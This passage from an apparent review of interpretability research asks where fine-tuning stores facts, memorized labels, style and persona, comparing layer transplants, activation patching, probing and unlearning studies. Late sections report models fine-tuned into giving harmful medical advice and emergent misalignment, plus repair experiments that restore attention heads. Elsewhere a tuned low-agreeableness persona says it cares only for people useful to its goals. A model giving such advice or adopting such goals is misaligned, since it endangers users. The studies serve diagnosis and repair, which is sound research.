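For some sentences, recall alone was enough in Gemma and Llama 3. GPT-2 XL had the strongest enrichment and could do fairly well without fine-tuned weights at the last token. Both routes mattered more when training used a lower learning rate and mixed in some ordinary text, and when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 real movies. With the movie articles, either route alone recovered only part of the accuracy, while the two together recovered nearly all of it.

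"Enough" is generous, because an answer counted as correct if the first token of the right name was among the model's five most probable tokens. The paper lists five randomly sampled predictions from Gemma with fine-tuned weights at the last token only. Four had the right name in the top five, but only one ranked it first. In another prediction, the model gave "John" a probability of 90% and the right name less than 1%.

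These results show where in a sentence the model uses what it learned, but not where in the network it is stored. To narrow down the layers, Nief and colleagues used the fact that a model trained only on "Tom Cruise starred with Josh Hartnett" usually can't complete "Josh Hartnett starred with". They trained one model on each pair of actors in a single order and another on both orders. The first learned the form of the task but not the reversed facts.

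They then copied weights from the second model into the first, again only at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, copying the MLP modules and attention output projections in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the accuracy. Leaving out the output projections made the hybrid model clearly worse. Copying the other attention weights made little difference, presumably because both models had already learned where to attend.

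This is deeper than the middle layers where Meng and colleagues' traces peaked. But they studied facts from pretraining, which the model may have seen in many contexts. Fine-tuning on only a few templates might store a fact closer to the output.

### Depth and the inferences that follow

Whether a fact is in early or late layers can affect what the model is able to do with it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, taught a 32-layer model, OLMo-7b, two kinds of facts about invented people. They then tested inferences that combined each new fact with something the model already knew:

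- After learning "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the model had to name the language that people in John Doe's city speak. The new fact comes first in this chain: John Doe → Tokyo → Japanese.
- After learning "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", it had to name the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple. Here the new fact comes second: Senso-ji → Tokyo → John Doe.

Feng and colleagues either froze some layers during fine-tuning, or fine-tuned the whole model and then reverted the same layers. The table shows the average rank of the right answer among 20 options, where 0 is best and guessing gives 9.5.

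| Layers at their pretrained values | New fact comes first: fact | Inference | New fact comes second: fact | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| All | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| First 24, frozen | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8, frozen | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| First 24, reverted | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8, reverted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |

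Freezing either group of layers did not stop the model from learning the facts, but it determined which inferences worked. This makes sense if the model completes a chain in order as it moves through the layers. To get from John Doe to Japanese, it has to find Tokyo early enough for later layers to look up the language. To get from Senso-ji to John Doe, it finds Tokyo first, so the link from Tokyo to its mayor has to be in a later layer.

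The reverted models show where ordinary training stored the facts. Reverting the first 24 layers gives the same hybrid as transplanting the last eight, so these models also show how much of the improvement on the mayor facts each group of layers recovers alone. The last eight layers recovered (9.10 − 0.95) / 9.10, or 90%, and the first 24 recovered 99%. Either group was nearly sufficient by itself, which is close to the spare-copy case in the two-switch example.

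The late copy supports inferences from the same facts much better than the early one. The last eight layers alone kept 99% of the improvement, while the first 24 kept only 42%. Testing only direct recall would therefore suggest that both groups store the facts almost equally well, while testing only inferences would suggest that the facts are mainly in the late layers.

Feng and colleagues present this as a reply to both sides of the editing debate. They found facts at many depths rather than at a single storage site, and a gradient-based estimate suggested that late attention heads store some of them, as do MLP modules. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also cites earlier work to support storage in both kinds of module. Feng and colleagues argue that location still matters, because an edit at only one depth may leave some inferences unchanged. They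 therefore recommend editing facts at every depth.

The experiments used only 20 facts of each kind. At one higher learning rate, the model seemed to learn the facts just as well but did much worse on the inferences. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 could also make such inferences, though less reliably.

Feng and colleagues also asked whether a model stores a fact separately from the ability to draw inferences from it. They invented a rule that assigned an animal to each city, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained a model on the "dax" facts, then on the "wug" statements, and recorded the weight update from the second stage. Finally, they added this update to another model that had learned different facts, with the same people assigned to other cities:

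grafted model = model with different facts + (model after both stages − model after facts only)

The grafted model mostly gave the animals that matched its own facts, and their average rank improved from 9.13 to 1.13. If the update had contained only memorized pairs of people and animals, the model would have given the original animals. As a control, Feng and colleagues grafted an update from training on the "wug" statements without teaching the facts first, and the average rank of the matching animals was 8.38. The original animals' rank also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the update contained some memorized pairs along with the general rule.

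### The same fact in a different phrasing

A hybrid can also fail a test because of how the question is worded. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught two copies of a small model the same 1,000 invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". They had first trained one copy on other capitals in five phrasings, including questions and commands, and the other copy on those capitals only as statements.

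Both copies then completed the original statement with 99.5% and 99.7% accuracy. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the copy trained only on statements never gave the right answer, while the other was right 97.7% of the time. Training on the new facts four times as long did not help. Even when the earlier examples gave the wrong capitals, they raised accuracy on this phrasing to 63.9%.

The first copy had still learned the facts. Jang and colleagues took its activation at the last token of a prompt that worked and put it in the same place in the prompt that failed, which raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. Using a random vector of the same size or replacing the activation at the country's name had no effect. They also shifted this activation during fine-tuning, without changing the training sentences. The resulting model answered "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3% of the time instead of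 2.4%, with no intervention during the test.

A low score after a layer transplant could occur because the copied layers lack the fact or because the recipient network cannot retrieve it with that prompt. Testing each hybrid with several phrasings of the prompt would help distinguish these causes. Jang and colleagues did not try to find which layers hold the facts.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) similarly distinguishes facts that support new inferences from facts that a model can only recall. The ease with which a linear probe could read a fact before fine-tuning was a better predictor of the fact's use in later inferences than recall was. A fact's usefulness may therefore depend partly on how the model represented it before fine-tuning, as well as on where fine-tuning stores new information.

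### Memorized examples

A classifier can only learn an image's wrong label by memorizing it, so the label resembles an isolated fact. Earlier studies concluded that this memorization happens in the last few layers, partly because probes could not predict the wrong labels from earlier layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested this by changing weights. They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, trained several classifiers until they had memorized those images, and then reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training.

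Rewinding the final layers had little effect on the memorized labels. The layers that mattered most for these labels differed between networks, and they were usually the same ones that mattered for correctly labeled images.

In a second, more direct test, Maini and colleagues reset a layer to its random starting values and retrained it using only the correctly labeled images, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels. The retrained layer had not been trained on those labels, so the other layers must have contained enough information to produce them. A failure to recover the wrong labels would have been harder to interpret, because retraining might have found a different solution. When one layer of a digit classifier was retrained, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% and then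 fell below 10%.

Maini and colleagues then tested individual units by disabling the most important ones for each image until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 units for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one, and the units were scattered over several layers. They concluded that memorization is confined to a few units but not to a few layers. Alternatively, memorized predictions might just be more fragile. A mislabeled cat still looks like a cat, so a small disturbance could change the answer even if many units helped store the wrong label.

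They could also choose the location in advance. During training, they kept some units always active and switched on a small set of others only for particular images. Disabling the second group after training reduced how often the network gave mislabeled CIFAR-10 training images their wrong labels from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labeled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, apparently because many of the images the network now got wrong were unusual or ambiguous ones that it had also memorized.

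The survey *SoK* (2023) concludes that memorization can be localized, though there is no clear consensus on the details. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) trained language models to memorize wrong labels in 12 classification tasks and found that the layers involved depended on the task. That would help explain why studies of different tasks disagree.

### Restoring what unlearning changed

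Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model, often by fine-tuning it to stop giving certain answers. If this erases the knowledge from the weights, restoring the original weights in the right place should bring it back. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried restoring weights in two 7-billion-weight models that had been fine-tuned to unlearn well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter.

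In models that had undergone unlearning, Hong and colleagues restored the MLP matrices thought to store facts, the same kind that ROME edits, in a few neighboring layers at a time. This recovered almost none of the lost knowledge at any depth, but restoring internal signals from the original model recovered much of it. They concluded that unlearning had mainly changed how the models retrieved the knowledge and had left the knowledge itself largely in place.

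The comparison is somewhat uneven because the restored activations already include what earlier layers computed, and near the output they may contain most of the answer. Reverting the weights that control retrieval would be a fairer test of where unlearning changed the model. Still, the MLP matrices were evidently not the main problem, at least in any small group of layers.

It also seems hard to change retrieval selectively. As unlearning progressed, the models' answers to unrelated questions changed too. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) report a similar trade-off across existing methods, which tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model's general abilities.

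## Style in images and text

Style is how a model expresses something, such as the texture of a picture or the tone of a reply, while content is what it depicts or says. Swapping layers can separate style from content in image generators, where the result is easy to see. Few studies of text have tested individual layers.

### Faces from two generators

StyleGAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture, usually a face. Its first layers work on a 4 × 4 grid, and later groups of layers work at increasing resolutions, up to 1024 × 1024. In *Resolution Dependent GAN Interpolation for Controllable Image Synthesis Between Domains*, Pinkney and Adler (2020) took a model trained on photographs of faces and fine-tuned a copy on about 5,000 faces from ukiyo-e, a type of Japanese print. They then built hybrids by taking all layers up to a chosen resolution, such as 16 × 16, from one model and the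 rest from the other.

A hybrid with the print model's low-resolution layers and the photo model's high-resolution layers produced faces with the structure of a ukiyo-e portrait and the texture of a photograph. The opposite hybrid produced faces shaped like those in photographs but rendered like prints. A second experiment used a model fine-tuned on only about 300 cartoon faces. The cartoon model's low-resolution layers gave the hybrid's faces large eyes and small chins, while the photo model's other layers kept the skin realistic.

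Across the two ukiyo-e hybrids, the low-resolution updates were enough to transfer the shape, and the shape disappeared without them. The same was true of the high-resolution updates and texture. Few experiments on language models have such a clear result, but the evidence here is only pictures, including 24 unselected examples from each hybrid, with no scores.

*StyleAlign* (2021) reports that swapping works less well when the two kinds of picture are very different, because fine-tuning then changes the layers more, and layers from the two models no longer fit together.

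### Two blocks of SDXL

SDXL generates pictures from text prompts by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Its network contains 11 transformer blocks, and the six in the middle have ten attention layers each. In *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA* (2024), Frenkel, Vinker and colleagues looked for the blocks that control content and style. They used 400 pairs of prompts, with objects representing content and colors representing style. They gave one of the six blocks a different prompt from the rest of the network and checked how the picture changed. They chose block 4 for content and block 5 for style.

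They then fine-tuned only those two blocks, using LoRA, to reproduce a single picture from the prompt "A [v]", where [v] is a placeholder. Nothing in the training told either block what to learn. To draw the subject of one picture in the style of another, they trained on each picture separately and combined the updates:

block 4 = original + update from the content picture

block 5 = original + update from the style picture

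The combination needs no further training. In a user study, 34 people preferred B-LoRA's results to those of three other methods in 88 to 94% of cases, depending on the other method. Participants judged style and content together, so the votes don't show how well the method separates the two.

Frenkel and colleagues also measured how similar the output was to the original style picture and the original content picture, with 1 as the maximum. B-LoRA scored 0.881 for style and 0.790 for content, almost the same as an earlier method, SWAG (0.883 and 0.788). Another method, StyTr2, scored lower for style (0.83) but higher for content (0.854). Both scores use the same image features, so a result that looks more like one original may look less like the other.

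These comparisons test the whole method, so the trials with other pairs of blocks are more informative about the choice of blocks. Training blocks 4 and 5 reproduced pictures best, but blocks 2 and 5 also worked fairly well. Frenkel and colleagues suspect that block 5 had to learn some of the content when paired with block 2. If so, what a block stores depends partly on which other blocks are free to change. B-LoRA shows that two blocks can store content and style fairly separately, but ordinary fine-tuning might distribute them differently.

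### Color, detail and leakage

In *SplitFlux*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar prompt test on Flux, a newer image generator with 57 transformer blocks. They gave some of the blocks a prompt naming a different object or color and recorded how often the picture changed to match, using 100 pictures for each kind of prompt.

| Blocks given the new prompt | Object changed | Color changed |
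|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 to 29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 to 57 | 0% | 95% |
| 20 to 57 | 100% | 100% |

This supports the idea that separate blocks handle content and style, with little overlap. However, both studies used color to represent style, so they show only which blocks respond to words for colors. Brushwork or line might depend on different blocks.

Fine-tuning separated content and style less cleanly. When Yang and colleagues used only the updates to the content blocks, the subject often lost its identity or structure. Adding the updates to blocks 30, 31 and 32 preserved the subject better but also brought in more of the original style. Similarly, B-LoRA often stores an object's color in the style block, even when the color is important for recognizing the object. It can also treat the background of the style picture as part of the style.

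Several later methods build on B-LoRA's division and modify it. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) describes the division as coarse, because B-LoRA could not recover a subject's ordinary appearance from a stylized picture. Its 2025 conference version adds that one block cannot capture all the information in a finely detailed picture, and trains additional blocks for both content and style. *ConsisLoRA* (2025) found that content leaked into the style update when both were trained together, so it trains the content update first and then holds it fixed. *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) still assigns content and style to separate blocks.

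Yang and colleagues also compared their method with B-LoRA on 40 pictures. B-LoRA's images scored 0.547 for similarity to the original content, while their method's scored 0.808. But an ordinary LoRA on Flux scored 0.756, so most of the difference probably comes from using a newer image generator.

### Mixing authors layer by layer

The closest text experiment is in *AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used ten authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. For each author, the researchers had a language model paraphrase passages in neutral prose, then trained a LoRA update for Llama 3.1 8B to turn the paraphrases back into the originals.

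To imitate a new author from 16 short texts, they mixed the updates for a few similar authors. Each update had its own mixing weight in each of the 32 layers:

update in layer l = m₁ₗ × (author 1's update) + m₂ₗ × (author 2's update) + …

Reinforcement learning adjusted the mixing weights so that the model would rewrite sentences in the new author's style without changing their meaning. The joint score was the geometric mean of a style score, from a network trained to recognize authors' styles, and a meaning score, which measured whether the original and the rewrite implied each other. The test therefore holds content roughly constant and uses the meaning score to check this.

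With a separate weight for each layer, the best mix scored 0.16 for style, 0.83 for meaning and 0.34 overall. With one weight per author, the scores were 0.13, 0.78 and 0.29. The layer-by-layer method also did better on two measures not used in training. But it had about 128 adjustable weights instead of three, so some of its advantage may come simply from having more weights to adjust.

On average, layers 14 to 21 received the largest positive weights, the early layers received small ones, and layers 24 to 31 received mostly negative ones. Thillainathan and colleagues conclude that most stylistic information is around the middle layers. The evidence for this is indirect:

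- The weights varied widely between target authors.
- A large mixing weight has little effect in a layer where the update itself is small.
- The negative weights in late layers might help preserve meaning and reveal little about style.

Adding the mixed update only to layers 14 to 21, and then only to the other layers, would be a more direct test.

The style score is also uncertain. For meaning, human ratings of the rewrites correlated moderately with the automatic score (0.47), but for style there was almost no correlation (0.10). The raters also barely agreed with one another about style.

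### Personality updates to the whole model

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) changed a model's personality by adding weight updates to every layer at once, so their results do not show which layers store it. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on dialogues expressing a high or low level of each of five traits, such as extraversion. They then added each copy's weight changes to the original model at different strengths, interviewed the resulting model using a standard personality questionnaire, and had a GPT model score the answers from 1 to 5.

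Changing the strength of the update moved agreeableness from 1.1 to 4.9. This affected what the model said as well as its tone. A model with low agreeableness wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it achieve its goal. The researchers also counted linguistic features in the models' descriptions of themselves, but the content of those descriptions was not fixed either.

The results of subtracting the updates suggest that they contained more than the intended traits. Without any update, the model scored 2.80 for extraversion. Subtracting the high-extraversion update lowered the score to 1.35, as expected, but subtracting the low-extraversion update, which should have raised it, gave 2.75. For all five traits, subtracting the low-trait update left the score below the original model's, although the paper describes the effect as an increase. Some answers included disclaimers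 about being an AI, so subtraction may have removed a general tendency to talk about oneself.

Sun, Baek and Kim compared the activations of the tuned models with those of the original, layer by layer. On the personality questions, the activations differed more in deeper layers, especially after layer 16. On math problems, they found no significant difference. Activations in the deeper layers may differ only because those layers receive different inputs, so this comparison does not show where personality is stored.

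### Persona in the activations

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations as it runs, to push the output in some direction. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) made such vectors by comparing activations under two kinds of system prompts (instructions that set the model's general behavior). One kind asked for a persona and the other was neutral. The six personas included humorous, passionate and evil.

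In Llama 3.1 8B, the persona vector's direction changed sharply at the attention module in layer 14 and stayed stable afterward. Adding the vector to that module's output strengthened the persona substantially, while adding vectors to MLP outputs had little effect. Three attention heads accounted for much of the result. In Qwen2.5 7B, the corresponding module was in layer 20 for most personas. Gemma 3 and one version of Qwen3 had no such clear transition.

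The vectors come from contrasting prompts, so these heads may mainly carry the persona from the prompt to the answer. A persona learned through fine-tuning might be stored elsewhere. *As X, Do Y* (2026) found that a prompted persona depends on the model attending back to the prompt. Copying a single residual stream vector from a run with the persona prompt closed only about 13% of the gap in predictions, and copying predicted vectors at several layers did not help.

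In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B as a terse nurse but replaced the K/V cache in some layers with the cache from a run as an anxious programming student. This cache stores the attention data that lets new tokens use earlier ones. Replacing the cache in layers 1 to 8 transferred almost none of the student's typical phrases. Replacing it in layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 of these phrases per 100 words, and replacing it in layers 21 to 31 produced 10.5 but made the text very repetitive.

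The middle layers worked best by phrase count, but the phrases included "bootcamp" and the student's name as well as "um" and "I'm so sorry", so the count reflects content as well as tone. The stored data also came from the student's own answers, so the model could have copied words from them. The experiment used one pair of personas, one question and ten short answers per setting.

Probes give less precise locations. Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, prompted 11 models to answer with one of three personalities, then trained probes to identify the personality. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the information available to the probe rose from 0.42 in the first four layers to 1.10 in layers 12 to 15, then stayed flat. The maximum for three equally common labels is probably the natural logarithm of 3, which is also 1.10. Accuracy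 was apparently almost perfect by then, so the scores could not distinguish between the later layers. The probes may also have been detecting the instruction in the prompt.

*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) reports that probes could distinguish a user's own writing from neutral AI-generated text at every layer, and more easily in deeper ones. The inputs were the same for both, which helps control for content, but the probes might have learned to recognize AI-generated text instead of the user's style. Steering worked best in the middle to later layers.

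Another study, *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), places style in late layers, with the strongest effect at layer 18. But its statistical test selected 83% of the neurons it examined in layers 16 to 23 (27,122 of 32,768), so it hardly narrows down the location. Other activation studies point to middle layers. *The Geometry of Persona* (2025) found that steering worked best in layers 14 to 16, and *DPN-LE* (2026) found that opposite personality traits became separable from layer 12 in Llama 3 8B.

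The author mixes, the swaps of stored attention data and the steering experiments all point to layers between 9 and 21 of the same 32-layer Llama. The agreement is loose because this range covers 41% of the network and the studies measured quite different things.

### Why text is harder

StyleGAN's design helps separate shape from texture. In a 1024 × 1024 picture, each cell of a 16 × 16 grid covers 64 × 64 pixels, so layers working on that grid can place an eye, but later layers have to add fine detail such as individual eyelashes. The layers of a language model have no such division. They all work on the same residual stream, and any of them could affect either the subject or the choice of words.

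Blocks 4 and 5 of SDXL both work at 32 × 32, so resolution cannot explain the B-LoRA result. The result may arise partly because objects and colors are easy to vary independently. Changing a chair from red to blue leaves it a chair, whereas changing the words of a sentence often changes its meaning.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, describe the problem in terms of probabilities. Let C(c) be the probability that an author writes about content c, and S(t | c) the probability that the author expresses that content as text t. The probability of seeing text t from the author is then:

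T(t) = sum over all c of C(c) × S(t | c)

A collection of an author's work reflects both the author's style and the subjects the author writes about. A model fine-tuned on the work of a novelist who writes about the sea could learn to write about ships, and its style score might rise even if it hasn't learned the novelist's style.

A fair test would vary style and facts separately. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on invented facts in ornate prose, and another copy on different invented facts in plain prose. If late layers store style and earlier ones store facts, a hybrid with the first copy's late layers and the second copy's earlier layers should output the second copy's facts in ornate prose. The opposite hybrid should output the first copy's facts in plain prose. Repeating the experiment with the styles exchanged would check whether the result depended on the particular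 facts used.

An experiment would need to score style and facts separately. The style score should come from a classifier trained on other topics, and human readers should check it. Lasbordes and colleagues used a fairly similar design and found that later layers strongly influenced which language a model reasoned in, but a language is much easier to identify than a tone.

Wang and colleagues trained one LoRA update on style-neutral statements and used it to estimate which directions in the activations carried content. They then trained a second update on the original texts while removing those directions inside selected attention modules. This improved both the recognition and the imitation of authors, which suggests that style and content can occupy partly different directions within the same layer. A test for a boundary between layers might therefore not find one.

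## Why weight swaps, probes and activation patching can disagree

Weight experiments and activation experiments often locate the same behavior in different parts of a network. The clearest case so far is instruction following, where the two methods ranked different components highest in the same models. Both results can be correct because the methods measure different things.

### One change, three methods

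In a simple two-layer model, layer 1 multiplies the input x by a number a and writes the result into the residual stream, where x also remains. Layer 2 copies the result to the model's output. In the base model a is 0, and in the tuned model it is 1. Layer 2 is identical in both. For x = 5, the base model outputs 0 and the tuned model outputs 5.

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the layer's weights from the tuned model into the base model | Recovers 100% | Recovers 0% |
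| Copy the layer's output from a tuned run into a base run | Recovers 100% | Recovers 100% |
| Probe the base model for x after the layer | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Only the weight transplant identifies layer 1 as the one layer that fine-tuning changed. Copying layer 2's weights does nothing because they are the same in both models. Copying layer 2's output restores the answer because that output includes the effect of layer 1. The probe succeeds everywhere, even in a model that always outputs 0, because x is still in the stream whether or not the model uses it. So the transplant shows where the weights changed, patching shows where the signal passes, and probing shows where the information is available.

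*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) proves that if a researcher copies the tuned model's outputs into the base model for every component that fine-tuning changed, on the same prompt, the base model reproduces the tuned one exactly. This works because the other components are the same in both models and now receive the same inputs. But copying layer 2's output also reproduces the tuned model, even though fine-tuning didn't change layer 2, so a full recovery from patching doesn't prove that the patched component changed.

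Adding up the results of separate patches can also count one effect twice. In the example, patching either layer alone recovers 100%, for a total of 200%, but patching both together also recovers 100%. Asiaee uses a similar chain to argue that patching one component at a time is fine for choosing candidates, but that a group's recovery has to be measured by patching the whole group together.

Most patching experiments compare one model on two prompts rather than two models. In the tuned model, patching either layer's activations between runs on 3 and 5 would change the answer, and would do so even if pretraining had set a to 1. Patching between a base model and a tuned model on the same prompt comes closer to showing what fine-tuning did, but it still follows the signal through layer 2.

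### Models with a known site

If the example is a fair guide, patching should be able to repair a behavior through components that training did not change. Patching appears to have done this in a small exploratory experiment in 2026. The model was a version of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give harmful medical advice, and the fine-tuning reportedly changed only the MLP matrices that write into the residual stream.

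The researcher divided the network into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP modules, ran the original model and the harmful one on the same text, and copied activations from the original into the harmful one. A step-by-step search then looked for a group of units whose copied activations made the answers safer without lowering the score on school science questions. It selected 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices. An AI judge rated the answers to 36 new medical questions without being told which model wrote each one.

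| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Harmful, with 17 heads' activations from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |

Patching the 17 heads closed 89% of the gap in safe answers, or (27 − 3) / (30 − 3). In a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, patching 14 units raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. The changed MLP modules probably write a signal into the stream, and the heads carry it to later tokens, as layer 2 does in the example. Replacing the heads' outputs stops the signal from reaching those tokens, so someone who saw only the patching results would probably conclude that the fine-tuning had stored the bad advice in attention heads.

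Fine-tuning may not have left the attention weights unchanged. The search began by keeping the 200 units that fine-tuning had changed most. If fine-tuning had changed only MLP matrices, and had done so in every layer, MLP slices would have filled all 200 places and the search could not have chosen any heads. Since it did choose heads, either fine-tuning changed the MLP modules in only a few layers and unchanged heads filled the remaining places, or fine-tuning changed attention weights as well.

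The experiment also tested only removal. The researcher did not copy the harmful model's 17 heads into the original to see whether they would install the behavior, but did try to install it by adding a single direction to the original model's activations. This shifted the model's multiple-choice scores but barely changed its written answers. Its preference for safe answers on multiple-choice questions fell from +25.1 to −0.2. When it wrote its own answers to 15 questions, only 2 were unsafe, compared with 1 after adding a random direction of the same size.

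Haseeb and Tahir (2026) ran a better-controlled repair experiment in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For each copy, they chose the five attention heads that did most to move the original model's activations toward a direction linked to misaligned answers. They then replaced those heads' outputs in the fine-tuned copy with the original model's. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

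| Fine-tuned on | No repair | Five chosen heads restored | Five random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones, and the last column averages ten random sets. The choice of heads therefore mattered, although all the rates come from only nine prompts. Three of the five chosen heads were the same in all three copies.

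This experiment can't serve as a known-site test, because the fine-tuning changed both attention and MLP weights and the search covered only heads. Restoring a head's output also undoes the effect of every earlier change that reaches the head. Resetting only the weights of those five heads to their original values would show how much the heads themselves had learned.

Asiaee built test cases in which the heads changed by fine-tuning were known. The first used a small transformer with 16 heads, of which fine-tuning changed only three. In the hardest version, three other heads were decoys whose activations changed a lot but hardly affected the output. The score was the number of heads in both the chosen set and the true set, divided by the number in either. Choosing the heads whose activations had changed most scored 0.48 on average, and choosing them by patching scored 0.80. Over five runs,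 patching would average 0.80 if it found all three heads in three runs and two of the three in the other two.

So patching can find the changed components. It did even better in a second test, finding all of them in a simple network whose classifier read the changed units directly. But that network had nothing like layer 2 between the changed units and the classifier, so the signal passed through the same place that training had changed.

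Ablation does worse on a related test. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) made language models memorize a new sentence by training only the output weights of a randomly chosen 0.1% of their MLP neurons. They then tested whether several methods could find those neurons by examining the trained model. Each method picked 0.1% of the neurons, so random guessing would find about 0.1% of the right ones.

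Ablation, which disables neurons to see which matter most, found 54% of the trained neurons in the smallest model but only 14% and 17% in two larger ones. A method that learned which neurons it could switch off without losing the sentence found 46 to 56% in all four models tested. So ablation can miss most of the neurons even when a known set did all the learning. Subtracting the original weights from the trained ones would have found every neuron in the set, but only because nothing else had changed. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more of the network, so a list of changed weights is rarely enough to show where a behavior is stored.

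Editing a fact in a model is another case where we know which weights changed. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) compared activations before and after an edit at a chosen layer, and found major changes from that layer onward. A map of changed activations would mark all those later layers as different, even though the edit didn't change their weights.

### Critical layers as merging targets

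Ablation can also mislead people who want to combine models. Nepal and colleagues found a few layers that math ability depends on, and a group of researchers informally tried to use this idea to move reasoning into a diffusion language model. Such a model fills in a block of tokens together and refines it over several steps, instead of writing one token at a time. The recipient, SDAR-4B, started from the same pretrained weights as the donor, Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

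The researchers set one layer's weights to zero at a time in both models. Layer 6 was critical in each. Without it, accuracy on grade-school math fell to 6.25%, or one right answer in 16, so the test probably had only 16 questions. They then replaced SDAR's layer 6 with Qwen's, or blended the two.

Early tests on 16 questions gave scores up to 100%. On the full set of 1,319 questions, the unmodified SDAR model scored 86 to 89%. It scored 79% with a 70/30 blend in layer 6 and 58 to 80% with that layer fully replaced. On a much harder set of 30 competition problems, the best of these merges scored 23% and the unmodified model 20%, a difference of at most one problem.

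We would expect this from the earlier p × (1 + u) example, because the layer that math depends on can differ from the one that training improved. Reasoning training changed Qwen most in layers 14 to 23, not in layer 6.

The merge also did damage. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the two models' activations matched closely just before layer 6 (0.89) but hardly at all just after it (0.07). This suggests that Qwen's layer 6 received a familiar input but produced an output that SDAR's later layers could not use well.

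The attempt is evidence against using critical layers as merging targets, but it is much weaker evidence that reasoning can't be moved into a diffusion model. Nobody transplanted layers 14 to 23. The researchers added Qwen's whole reasoning update to SDAR at strengths from 1% to 50%, and reported 0% accuracy every time. They attribute this to the update pointing in a direction unrelated to SDAR's own fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of 0.001. A mistake in the procedure looks more likely, because unrelated updates need not interfere with each other, even 1% of the update caused a total collapse, and blending 10% of the whole Qwen model into SDAR left its accuracy at 87%.

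### What can go wrong with transplants

The SDAR merges show that a copied layer can fail because it doesn't fit the rest of its new model. Zong and colleagues' refusal experiments had two other problems. Some blocks had little effect unless they were copied together, and the MLP matrices probably transferred more refusals than the attention matrices because they hold more weights.

### What can go wrong with patching

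Disabling one component of a network can cause others to compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another partly compensated for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might be expected to encourage such compensation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation for removing individual heads and found it for many heads in later layers, though it was usually incomplete. It occurred even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, with no later layer to compensate. The final normalization step probably contributes, since removing one head's output changes how strongly that step scales everything else.

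Compensation can distort the ranking of components by importance. Suppose one head adds 10 points to the right answer's score, but a backup supplies 7 of them when the head is disabled. Disabling the head then lowers the score by only 3 points, so it ranks below a head that adds 4 points and has no backup. Reverting a layer's weights has the same weakness, because later layers can compensate for the missing update.

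The choice of comparison input can matter just as much. Causal tracing, the method that placed facts in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, adds random noise to the subject of a sentence. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the test on 145 pairs of facts, both with noise and with the subject swapped for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with swapped subjects. The peaks with noise were two to five times as high, depending on how many neighboring layers they restored at once.

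Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network by giving it inputs unlike those it normally receives. For example, in a task about completing sentences with the right name, noise made an attention head that normally helps appear to hurt performance. They don't dismiss results obtained with noise, and swapped inputs gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tests on another model. But the evidence that facts are in the middle layers depends partly on how researchers corrupted the prompt.

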